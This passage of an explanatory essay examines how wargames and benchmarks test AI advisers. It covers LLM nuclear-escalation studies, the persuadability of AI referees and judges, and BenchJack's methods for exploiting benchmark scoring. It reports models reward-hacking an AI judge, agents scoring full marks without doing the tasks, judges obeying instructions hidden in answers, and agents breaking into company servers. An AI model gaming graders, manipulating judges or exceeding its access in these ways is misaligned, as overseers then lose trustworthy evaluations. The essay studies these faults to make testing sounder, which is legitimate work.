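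Two advisers then take the test. One recommends sailing at night and wins 55 per cent of its games, while the other finds the trick with the returning freighters and wins 98 per cent. The tester picks the second adviser, even though its plan would supply the island only one time in 20 and the first adviser's plan would work nearly half the time. The audit was competent and the fix was correct, but 65 was only a lower bound, and the true figure was 93.

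The last row shows a fault that a search for winning plans cannot expose. Chartering neutral ships is the best plan at sea, but the game undervalues it, so a program searching for high scores tries it once and drops it. An adviser that recommended it would come last. To find this kind of error, someone has to start with plans that experts think are good and ask why they lose.

### The statistics of a clean audit

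If an auditor runs many searches and none of them finds an exploit, the result does have a precise meaning. Let p be the probability that a single search by this particular searcher finds one. The probability that 60 independent searches all fail is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If p were 5 per cent, the chance that all 60 searches fail would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, and a higher p would make it lower still. So after 60 failed searches, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of searches gives this limit approximately. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 failed searches, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

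The calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If an auditor trains six agents and runs each one ten times, but each agent does much the same thing every time, he effectively has six searches and the limit on p is 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise any exploit a search finds. If they mistake half of all exploits for clever strategy, the limit after 60 clean reports is about 10 per cent.

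A low p may not be low enough, either. A searcher that succeeds in 2 per cent of searches has a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing in an audit of 60 searches. If the adviser under test is equally good at finding exploits, and each of 200 test games gives it the same opportunity as one search, it has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one.

All of these figures describe one searcher, with its own habits, rewards and computing budget. Suppose 60 naval officers independently playtest the original blockade game and all sail in convoys. The auditor can be confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of such officers would find the scattering exploit. A program that tries all 77 ways of dividing the freighters will find it every time. The officers' results are accurate, but they don't indicate what the program will find, just as the *Trillion Credit Squadron* designers' computer runs didn't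 indicate what Eurisko would find.

DARPA's call for proposals recognised the problem, noting that more creative agents would explore more of the possible strategies. But auditors can also narrow a search without meaning to. Chance and colleagues penalised any unit that strayed too far from the coastal battle, so that the agent would not waste time on irrelevant places. This makes sense for predicting an enemy's likely moves, but in an audit it would discourage the search from finding an exploit that began with a long detour. An adviser trained without that penalty would have no reason to avoid such a detour. No formula converts one searcher's p into another's, so researchers have to measure how well a weaker auditor protects a test against a stronger AI, as they have begun to do on AI benchmarks.

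## Nuclear crisis games played by language models: did the game or the model escalate?

Researchers who put language models (AI systems that learn from text and answer in text) into simulated nuclear crises usually study how the models behave more than who wins. They most often report that the models escalate. An auditor should be a little suspicious of this result, because a game can reward escalation just as the original blockade game rewards scattering. Almost any competent player would escalate in such a game.

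The early evidence came from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). They invented eight nations, gave each a history and goals, and had one model play all eight for 14 simulated days, choosing from a menu of 27 actions. They tested five models, all now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare, except from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

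### Payne's crisis game

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. That made 21 games, spread over seven scenarios that ranged from a test of an alliance to a threatened first strike. Each turn went like this:

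1. Each model assessed the crisis, the opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory from one side to the other.

The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw as verbal descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. A side won outright once it led by five points of territory. The game also ended if someone surrendered or if both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack in the same turn. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines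 of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, someone threatened a strategic strike, one aimed at major cities. The 95 per cent may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action from a limited strike upwards, and two of the six actions in that range are threats. It could include a game in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

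| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the tactical threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Made a strategic threat or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 per cent of those without one.

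The third row of the table is misleading about GPT-5.2. Payne's game included accidents, which gave any nuclear action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A tester who looked only at outcomes would rank GPT-5.2 as the most dangerous of the three because of these two accidents.

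### What the rules rewarded

In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. For example, if one side ordered all-out conventional war and its opponent ordered a limited nuclear strike, the opponent gained territory. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, and the possible endings did not include a negotiated settlement. Weuve and colleagues' warning about unstated victory conditions applies here too.

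No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and rather alarming. He suggests that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession widened the gap and lost territory. The models saw the result of every turn, so they could have worked this out even without being told.

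Another rule gave players a reason to use a nuclear weapon rather than only threaten to. Until a player had crossed the tactical threshold, the program treated a threat against cities as no stronger than a threat against military forces. Payne wanted the rule to preserve the importance of the first nuclear use.

Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, players read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another they read that "all options must be considered" if the regime's survival was at stake. A model's willingness to do what its briefing recommends is weak evidence about its character. The briefings did not dictate the result, though. For example, Claude opened its first-strike game against Gemini by returning its forces to their starting positions, arguing that the intelligence might be wrong.

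### A game in which the models found a way out

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States expected similar escalation in their own game. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own agendas and could propose any move. Over several turns they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations, which fall below Payne's threshold for tactical use.

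League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition, but they do not claim to have shown this. They tried only three conditions, with a few runs of each. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players began without assigned goals and did not choose from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. The models may also have differed, since the essay doesn't name the ones that played.

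Even a few runs are enough to show that Payne's 95 per cent figure does not carry over to their game. With three runs of each condition, for example, there would be six runs without an assigned objective. If nuclear use were 95 per cent likely in each run, all six would stay below the threshold only about once in 64 million attempts.

The runs are much weaker evidence about the cause. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the objective. Suppose the players used nuclear weapons in all three runs with the objective and in none of the three without it. If the objective made no difference, all three nuclear runs would still fall in the condition with the objective one time in 20 by chance.

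Other game designs have produced different results. Leo Keay's RUSI article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use was usually limited and tended to begin when a side faced conventional defeat in the region. Keay's procedure made the model weigh escalation against restraint before deciding, which may explain some of the difference.

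### Disposition, training text or stated goals

Payne's best evidence that the models' dispositions affected their behavior is that different models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic threat and ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne also answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models' behavior. Each model played both sides and kept its own style, and he argues that the models would have behaved more alike if the historical cues had determined their behavior.

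This is a good argument that the models differ, but it does little to explain what they have in common. All three crossed the tactical threshold in most of their games, and the game they shared could be the cause. The difference between them is also fairly small. The percentages represent 12 of 14 appearances for Claude and 9 of 14 for GPT-5.2, counting a model's game against itself as two appearances, and the two models played different mixes of scenarios. The models differed from one another far less than GPT-5.2 differed between games with and without a deadline.

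Payne thinks a model's dispositions can change. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. He thinks this training made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the pressure of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He also admits that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios, because only some scenarios had deadlines.

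Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that escalation is what one should expect given the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while relatively few writers discuss how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and the doubts they express in private seldom reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2024.

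This would explain why models from three companies all escalated, since they probably learned from many of the same books. It explains less clearly why the same books would lead to war in one game and a way out of the crisis in another. Perhaps telling a model to win makes it draw on writing about coercion, in which case the training text and the goal both matter. The training text could also be the source of a model's disposition, so Panda and Reddie's explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with Payne's.

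Panda and Reddie also object to calling these games wargames. They think wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between models produce evidence only about models. But someone who wants to test an AI adviser needs evidence about models.

League and Dawson's evidence that stated goals matter comes mainly from their own third condition, and the older evidence is mixed. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals from the prompt, GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed no clear change. Average escalation did not change significantly for any of the three models, which still read histories of conflict and chose their actions from a menu.

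Some evidence suggests that including nuclear options on a menu does not by itself produce near-universal nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios, with five options that included a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Those two options made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than about 2 per cent. But answering a single question is very different from playing a long game, and these models were not trying to gain territory.

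The explanations can be told apart because they predict different things when the design changes. In their simplest forms, the predictions are:

| Change to the design | Disposition | Training text | Stated goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model, keep the game | Escalation may change a lot | Little change, if the models learned from similar text | Little change |
| Remove the assigned goal | Little change | Little change | Escalation falls |
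| Keep the rules, but retell the crisis as a dispute between companies | Each model keeps its style | Escalation falls | Little change |

### The experiment League and Dawson propose

League and Dawson want to start with one version of one model, one scenario and a few hundred runs. They would vary two things, whether players choose their moves freely or from a menu, and whether they choose their own goals or the game assigns them. That makes four versions of the game. The percentages below are invented, and show how often nuclear weapons might be used if each version had 100 runs:

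| | Goals matter | Only the combination matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free moves, chosen goal | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| Free moves, assigned goal | 70% | 15% | 90% |
| Menu, chosen goal | 20% | 15% | 90% |
| Menu, assigned goal | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Main effect of assigning a goal | 60 points | 40 points | 2 points |
| Main effect of the menu | 10 points | 40 points | 2 points |
| Interaction | 0 points | 70 points | 0 points |

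A main effect is the average difference that one feature makes. Where goals matter, the two versions with an assigned goal average 75 per cent and the two with a chosen goal average 15 per cent, so the main effect is 60 percentage points. The interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. Assigning a goal adds 60 points both with free moves and with a menu, so the interaction is zero.

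Where only the combination of an assigned goal and a menu matters, the main effects are misleading. Both are 40 percentage points, but assigning a goal raises nuclear use by only 5 points with free moves and by 75 with a menu. Someone who read only the averages would miss the practical lesson that removing either feature lowers nuclear use from 90 per cent to 15. League and Dawson's third condition is some evidence against this pattern, because their players used nuclear weapons with an assigned goal and, as far as the essay indicates, free moves.

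If neither feature matters, the cause is something that all four versions share. It could be the model's disposition or its training text, or it could be the scenario or a rule like Payne's that rewards escalation. The experiment used only one model and one scenario, which is not enough to distinguish these causes. League and Dawson plan to extend their findings to other models.

With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is up to about 10 points either way for a main effect and twice that for the interaction. The menu's 10-point effect is therefore close to the smallest the experiment can detect. Halving either margin would take four times as many runs.

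If the assigned goal is to settle the dispute on Red's terms, the experiment cannot show whether any assigned goal causes escalation or only an aggressive one. Adding a version that tells Red to end the crisis without a war would help. Switching from a menu to free moves may also introduce a referee, because someone has to decide what free moves achieve, and referees' decisions can vary.

### Why more runs do not remove a bias

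The experimental school of wargaming is right to want a few hundred runs rather than a few, because models often answer the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Payne's 21 games had to cover seven scenarios and six pairings of models, or 42 combinations, so he could not repeat many of them.

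But repetition only reduces random error. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still too high. Suppose a model would recommend a nuclear strike 20 per cent of the time, averaged over all reasonable descriptions of a crisis, but one particular wording raises this to 50 per cent. A tester who uses only that wording will get an estimate of roughly 40 to 60 per cent from 100 runs and 49 to 51 per cent from 10,000, so the extra runs make the wrong answer look more certain.

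League and Dawson discuss the model's bias, which is a nuisance when the model stands in for a human player. When the tester wants to evaluate the model itself, that bias is what the test should measure, and the distortion comes from the game.

To tell whether a game's design pushed a model to escalate, League and Dawson suggest comparing the model's play with mathematically optimal strategies, historical cases and human players. They admit that none of these comparisons fully solves the problem, since nobody has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

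### Changing what should not matter

Even without such data, a tester can run a useful check by changing features of the game that should make no difference and seeing whether the conclusion about the AI stays the same. Jensen and colleagues apply this principle to their own benchmark, crediting a model with a tendency only if it persists when the tester repeats a question or shuffles the options, since neither is a reason to answer differently.

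The language of the prompt seems a fair example of a detail that shouldn't change a model's decision, since the crisis is the same in English and Japanese. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another, where Claude's side was already winning and had no need to launch, the rates were 40 per cent in English and zero in Japanese.

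Touchent then ran a real two-by-two experiment on the winning scenario, varying the language of the prompt and the language in which the prompt told Claude to reason. Each version had 30 runs:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The main effect of the reasoning language is about 65 points, and the main effect of the prompt language is about 22. Touchent compares the 93 with the 80 and finds no significant effect of prompt language, but the effect averaged over all 120 runs is too large to be explained by chance. The interaction is 17 points, which chance could easily produce with so few runs.

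It is at least as worrying for a tester that Claude launched more often when told to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already. It launched in 40 per cent of the English runs without any instruction about reasoning, and in 93 per cent with this one.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Calling them hawkish would be consistent with this check but still premature, because the check covers only the features that the tester varies. Every prompt said that the leadership expected to win, none mentioned civilians, and launching always guaranteed a win.

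Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to nearly zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, because simple measures can control them. But if changing an easily overlooked setting can nearly halve the score, the original score partly reflected that setting.

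Unlike the temperature, the request to think about de-escalation should affect a good adviser's recommendations, as should goals, deadlines and the military balance. If an adviser recommends more force after its government orders it to win, that isn't a fault in the test. The identity of the state is harder to classify. Seven of Jensen and colleagues' eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a prejudice or a reasonable view of that country's position, and the researchers say their design can't show which.

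A legitimate change to a game can still show that a conclusion is too broad. In Payne's games, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. A tester who had used only one kind of game would have been confident about which model was the better strategist, even though the other kind would have shown the opposite. That tester could conclude only which model did better under the condition tested.

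In the blockade game, the tester could decide in advance that renaming the two sides, reordering the rules on the card and translating it should not affect the ranking of two advisers, then make those changes. If the ranking changes, it depends on the wording and is not a basis for choosing between the advisers. Jensen and colleagues also recommend checking whether a menu leaves out answers that the models would give without it.

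An adviser can also be too stable. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They take this as a sign that the model was reciting history instead of reasoning about the situation. They propose starting with games that match the historical record and gradually adding differences to find the point at which a model stops following that record.

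The tester therefore also has to change details that should affect the advice. An AI adviser trained on a lot of naval history might recommend three escorted convoys whether one warship can challenge one convoy a week or four. It would give the same answer in every language and with the rules in any order. Its advice would look sound under the repaired rule, but under the original rule it would miss a plan that always wins.

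## An experiment on AI referees: how far rulings change when nothing else does

Free moves, like those in League and Dawson's crisis game, need a referee, and an AI can now do that job. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which a language model can run every stage of a discussion game, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a student wargame in which the faculty decided the results of moves with help from a language model.

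A design audit should therefore cover the referee as well as the rules. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that wargamers wrongly see referees as "impartial controllers instead of dominant players". Whoever decides what each move achieves also decides the situation everyone else must respond to. Downes-Martin, who later chaired the 2017 working group, wanted analysts to study referees' behaviour as closely as they study the players'. He thinks the usual methods are least reliable on novel problems such as a regional nuclear conflict, where people have little experience or data.

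An adviser can persuade the referee to accept a poor move without intending to deceive it. If its developers trained it on scores from a similar AI, it may have learned what such a referee rewards. Judging the adviser's reasoning instead of its results does not remove the problem, because the reasoning is what persuades the referee.

### One action, two rulings

Epstein (2026) measured how much the referee alone can change in a game in *Thumb on the scale*. The exercise was about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script for six turns. Epstein used nine games, covering three standards of evidence with three sets of die rolls each. Each game had 42 actions, for a total of 378.

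For each action, the player states a chance of success and lists points for and against. The rulebook converts the stated chance into a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number between 1 and 20. The player then rolls and adds the number of points for, minus the number against, up to a limit of three either way. (There is a further adjustment for the player's resources.) The action succeeds if the total reaches the target. A stated chance of 60 per cent gives a target of 9, which 12 of the die's 20 faces reach, so without adjustments the formula returns the chance that the player claimed.

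In Epstein's example, a player claims 60 per cent and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it choose the target and how much to add to the roll. Gemini set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

The action had a 70 per cent chance of success under the rulebook and a 45 per cent chance under Gemini's ruling. The outcomes differ only if the die shows 7 to 11, which happens on one roll in four. Counting changed outcomes, as Epstein does, therefore understates how often referees disagree.

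He ruled on all 378 actions by four methods:

- **Rigid:** the rulebook's numbers stand.
- **Semi-rigid:** an AI referee starts from the rulebook's numbers, may adjust them within bounds, and has to give its reasons.
- **Free:** an AI referee sets the numbers itself and treats the player's stated chance as one more claim.
- **Panel:** four models from different developers rule freely and separately, and the median of their estimated chances decides.

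The single referees were Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Epstein kept the script the same even when a ruling changed. If the players had reacted, the situation would have differed from then on, and he could not have told which later differences came from the referee.

### Running the same referee twice

Epstein then had each of the two models rule on the same actions again, with the same die rolls. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

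| | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

As Epstein says, some difference between the columns is unsurprising, because a referee that starts from a given number has less reason to vary its rulings. But the semi-rigid referees did not just copy the rulebook. Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini, yet Opus's rulings varied less.

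Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7 per cent of semi-rigid outcomes and 17.5 per cent of free ones. Most of that is noise, because even the same model changes some outcomes when it is re-run. Epstein subtracts the average of the two models' re-run rates, which leaves about 3 percentage points under either method. With only nine games, even that could be chance. A tester would have gained more stability by giving either model a rulebook to start from than by choosing one model over the other.

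Epstein left each model's temperature at its default. A lower setting would probably make free rulings more consistent, but it would not make them better. A low re-run rate does not show that rulings are good, because a referee that always gives the same bad ruling has a rate of zero.

### Changes that the totals hide

The panel changed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total, so the number of passes rose only from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel.

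The new passes and new failures might not cancel out in a comparison of two AI advisers. Suppose each adviser had submitted half the actions. In the worst case, one would get all 24 new passes and the other all 16 new failures. The gap between their pass rates would then shift by 21 percentage points, while the overall pass rate rose by only two.

The panel's internal disagreements were a poor guide to this. Epstein had predicted that the panel would depart from the rulebook's outcome most often when its members were far apart, but the rate was 9 per cent when they were closest together and 10 to 11 per cent otherwise. The members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. With these models, an auditor would therefore have to rerun rulings to find out which ones are unreliable.

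Some of the changes affected the exercise's conclusions. One of its four published findings was that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine games under the rulebook, and in six to nine under the AI referees. The finding depends on whether one action succeeds, so it rests on only 15 rulings. If each of those had an independent 15 per cent chance of changing in a re-run, at least one would change 91 per cent of the time. The count changed in all four of Epstein's re-runs, rising once and falling three times.

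Another finding is that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents. It rests on 190 rulings whose effects add up until they cross a threshold. The finding held in all nine games under every method, except in a single re-run, where it held in eight. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about which referee to use. The advice is sensible, but four findings are too few to test it well, and a finding that rested on 11 rulings changed less than the one that rested on 15.

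### Steady rulings and correct ones

The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because Epstein had no correct answers or human rulings on the same actions to compare them with. He plans to have two wargamers rule blind on 40 of the actions. All the evidence comes from one exercise. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy whose exercise and game engine he used, and it could profit if these methods became popular. He discloses this. He has not released the engine, which will make the work harder to repeat.

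For an audit, the most important gap is that the players followed a script, so none of them tried to exploit the referee. The rulebook would have been an easy target. A player whose plan deserves a 30 per cent chance can claim 95 per cent, and the formula will then pass the plan on any roll except a 1. The rigid method never changes its mind, yet it offers no protection against a player who exaggerates. (Epstein points out that rigid adjudication normally uses tables of independent data, which a player's claims cannot affect.)

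The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes playtests in which people worked alongside an AI assistant. The centre first had the AI play a whole wargame by itself. The AI told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the first playtest with people, it explained the rules well but was less good at carrying them out. The centre then repeated the playtest with the rules in structured formats, and reports that the AI followed them significantly better and gave significantly clearer rulings.

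The centre gives no figures, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the structured version was the second attempt. The improvement is also only in verification, because a referee that follows every rule will follow the faulty ones too.

### Persuading an AI judge

The closest evidence on players who do try to win over the referee comes from studies of AI judges, language models that score work by people or other models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models of varying skill argued the cases as advocates, each on a randomly assigned side, and 20 set-ups of various models judged them. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 per cent to more than 90 per cent of trials, depending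 on the judge. Each would have won about half the time if the judges had looked only at the merits of the case.

This may not be a fault, because a judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis also had a model argue against a copy of itself that had read a summary of the arguments in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, mostly by a small margin, so the content of the arguments had some effect. Two law graduates also compared the arguments. Both agreed with the AI judges on the best advocate, but neither agreed with them on the worst. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so it is hard to say how much of the persuasion was deserved.

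A judge that is swayed by the order of the arguments is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, judges changed between 11 and 58 per cent of their verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that five models from 2024 and 2025 hardly favoured whichever answer came first. This does not contradict Suttle and Lillis, because Soumik used pairs of identical answers to measure a consistent preference for one position. The judge that changed 58 per cent of its verdicts had no such preference, and chose the first party 51 per cent of the time. Its changes went in both directions and cancelled out, much as the panel's did in Epstein's experiment.

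Soumik did find a strong preference for formatting. He gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which can add headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted answer 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. An adviser could therefore gain a good deal by presenting its plan as a list.

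Grading mathematics is a cleaner test, because persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions, for example by claiming that the method matched reasoning the judge had supported in the past. All 14 judges were susceptible, and scores rose by up to 8 per cent. The judges were older models, the best of them GPT-4o, so current models may be less susceptible.

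In many wargames, the adviser is the only one arguing for its move. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by letting each judge decide a case unaided and then giving it an argument for the other side only. In one version the judge saw just the argument, and in the other it also saw its own earlier verdict. These are some of the rates at which judges changed their verdicts, with a range where two settings of the same model differed:

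| Judge | Argument alone | Argument after its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

The last column suggests that with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as referee, letting players appeal rulings might mostly reward whichever adviser complained, though appeals seem fair and may improve games among people. The table also shows that when somebody is trying to persuade the referee, the choice of model can matter far more than Epstein's 3 points suggest.

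### Fixed rules or free rulings

Fixed rules give the same answer every time. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* notes that they also let people play without a referee. A tester can therefore run thousands of games with little effort, but an adviser that plays that many can learn where the rules are weak.

The same thing can happen with a fixed marking scheme, even when an AI judge applies it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical questions, rewarding them when an AI judge found that their answers met a fixed list of criteria. On a separate set of questions, that judge's score for the largest model rose to 72 per cent. A stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31 per cent and then fell to about 28. If the stronger judge were simply stricter, that would explain the gap between the scores, but not why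 its score fell while the first judge's kept rising. The model was apparently learning to satisfy the first judge without giving better answers.

Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step of training, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. In a similar experiment with science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50 to 57 per cent. The score still fell well below its peak, so varying the criteria slowed the exploitation but did not stop it.

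A free referee can close a loophole as soon as it detects one. If a player claims a 95 per cent chance of success for a plan that deserves 30, the referee can set the chance at 30. But the player may also persuade it to accept 95, and even if nobody tries to persuade it, about one outcome in seven will change when it rules on the same case again.

Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise whose value depends on how far the referee may depart from the rules. Each point on a 20-sided die's target is worth 5 percentage points, so if the referee may move the target by at most three, a persuasive adviser can gain no more than 15 percentage points. The same limit applies to corrections, so the referee can cut the false claim of 95 per cent only to 80. Correcting it fully would take a limit of 13, which would also let a persuasive adviser raise a plan's chance of success from 30 per cent to 95.

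Two RAND wargamers, in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, consider AI fairly safe to use on familiar topics, where people can check its results by other means, and much riskier on poorly understood ones. That suggests giving the referee only the decisions that the rules cannot handle. Epstein similarly recommends that a program settle everything it can check mechanically and that the tester report how much of the score depends on the referee. In the blockade game, a program could count the shiploads while the referee ruled only on moves such as chartering neutral ships. If the referee controlled 15 per cent of the score, changing the referee could not move the score by more than that, although two advisers with similar scores might still swap ranks.

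An auditor could also use Epstein's method to attack the referee directly, by submitting each action once in plain words and once in persuasive words, with the same facts and the same die roll. If 15 per cent of outcomes change on a re-run under free adjudication, noise alone would change about 57 of 378. Those changes should go either way about equally often, so they would move the total number of passes by more than 15 only about one time in 20. The margin should be wider if many of the actions are alike, as they were in Epstein's nine games. If the persuasive versions got 40 more passes than the plain ones, the wording would almost certainly be responsible.

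## Weaker AI auditors and stronger exploiters: evidence from AI benchmarks

No one seems to have measured how well a weaker AI can remove exploits from a wargame before a stronger AI plays it. The closest measurements come from AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a program. A benchmark might ask an AI agent to repair software, then test the result. Sometimes an agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring to get full marks without doing the work. In 2026 several groups used AI agents to find such exploits and repair the scoring, and two of them then let stronger models attack the repaired scoring.

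### BenchJack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that takes a coding agent through an audit in three stages:

1. The agent maps the benchmark. It works out how a test starts, what the AI under test can see and change, and where the scoring program handles anything that AI has produced.
2. It scans the benchmark for eight classes of flaw.
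3. It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the normal way, and may use only the information and actions that an AI would have in an ordinary test.

Three of the eight classes concern access. The AI under test may share a workspace with the scoring program, the AI may have permissions it does not need, or the scoring program may run code that the AI wrote. Two more classes cover correct answers that the AI can reach and scoring programs that rely on a report the AI could have altered. The last three are weaknesses in the scoring method, which may match words too loosely, have gaps in its logic, or use an AI judge that follows instructions hidden in a submitted answer.

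BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the ones that affected every task explain the scores.

Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks, and ran BenchJack again. The original exploits now failed almost everywhere, but BenchJack found new ones, and the exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had more secure designs, and the researchers repaired them further. Within three rounds, their exploitable share fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and it reached zero on two of them.

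The other six benchmarks have riskier designs, in which the AI and the scoring program may run in the same process. Wang and colleagues conclude that only a redesign can fix that. The success on the other four is also uncertain, because a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a better searcher might have found some.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

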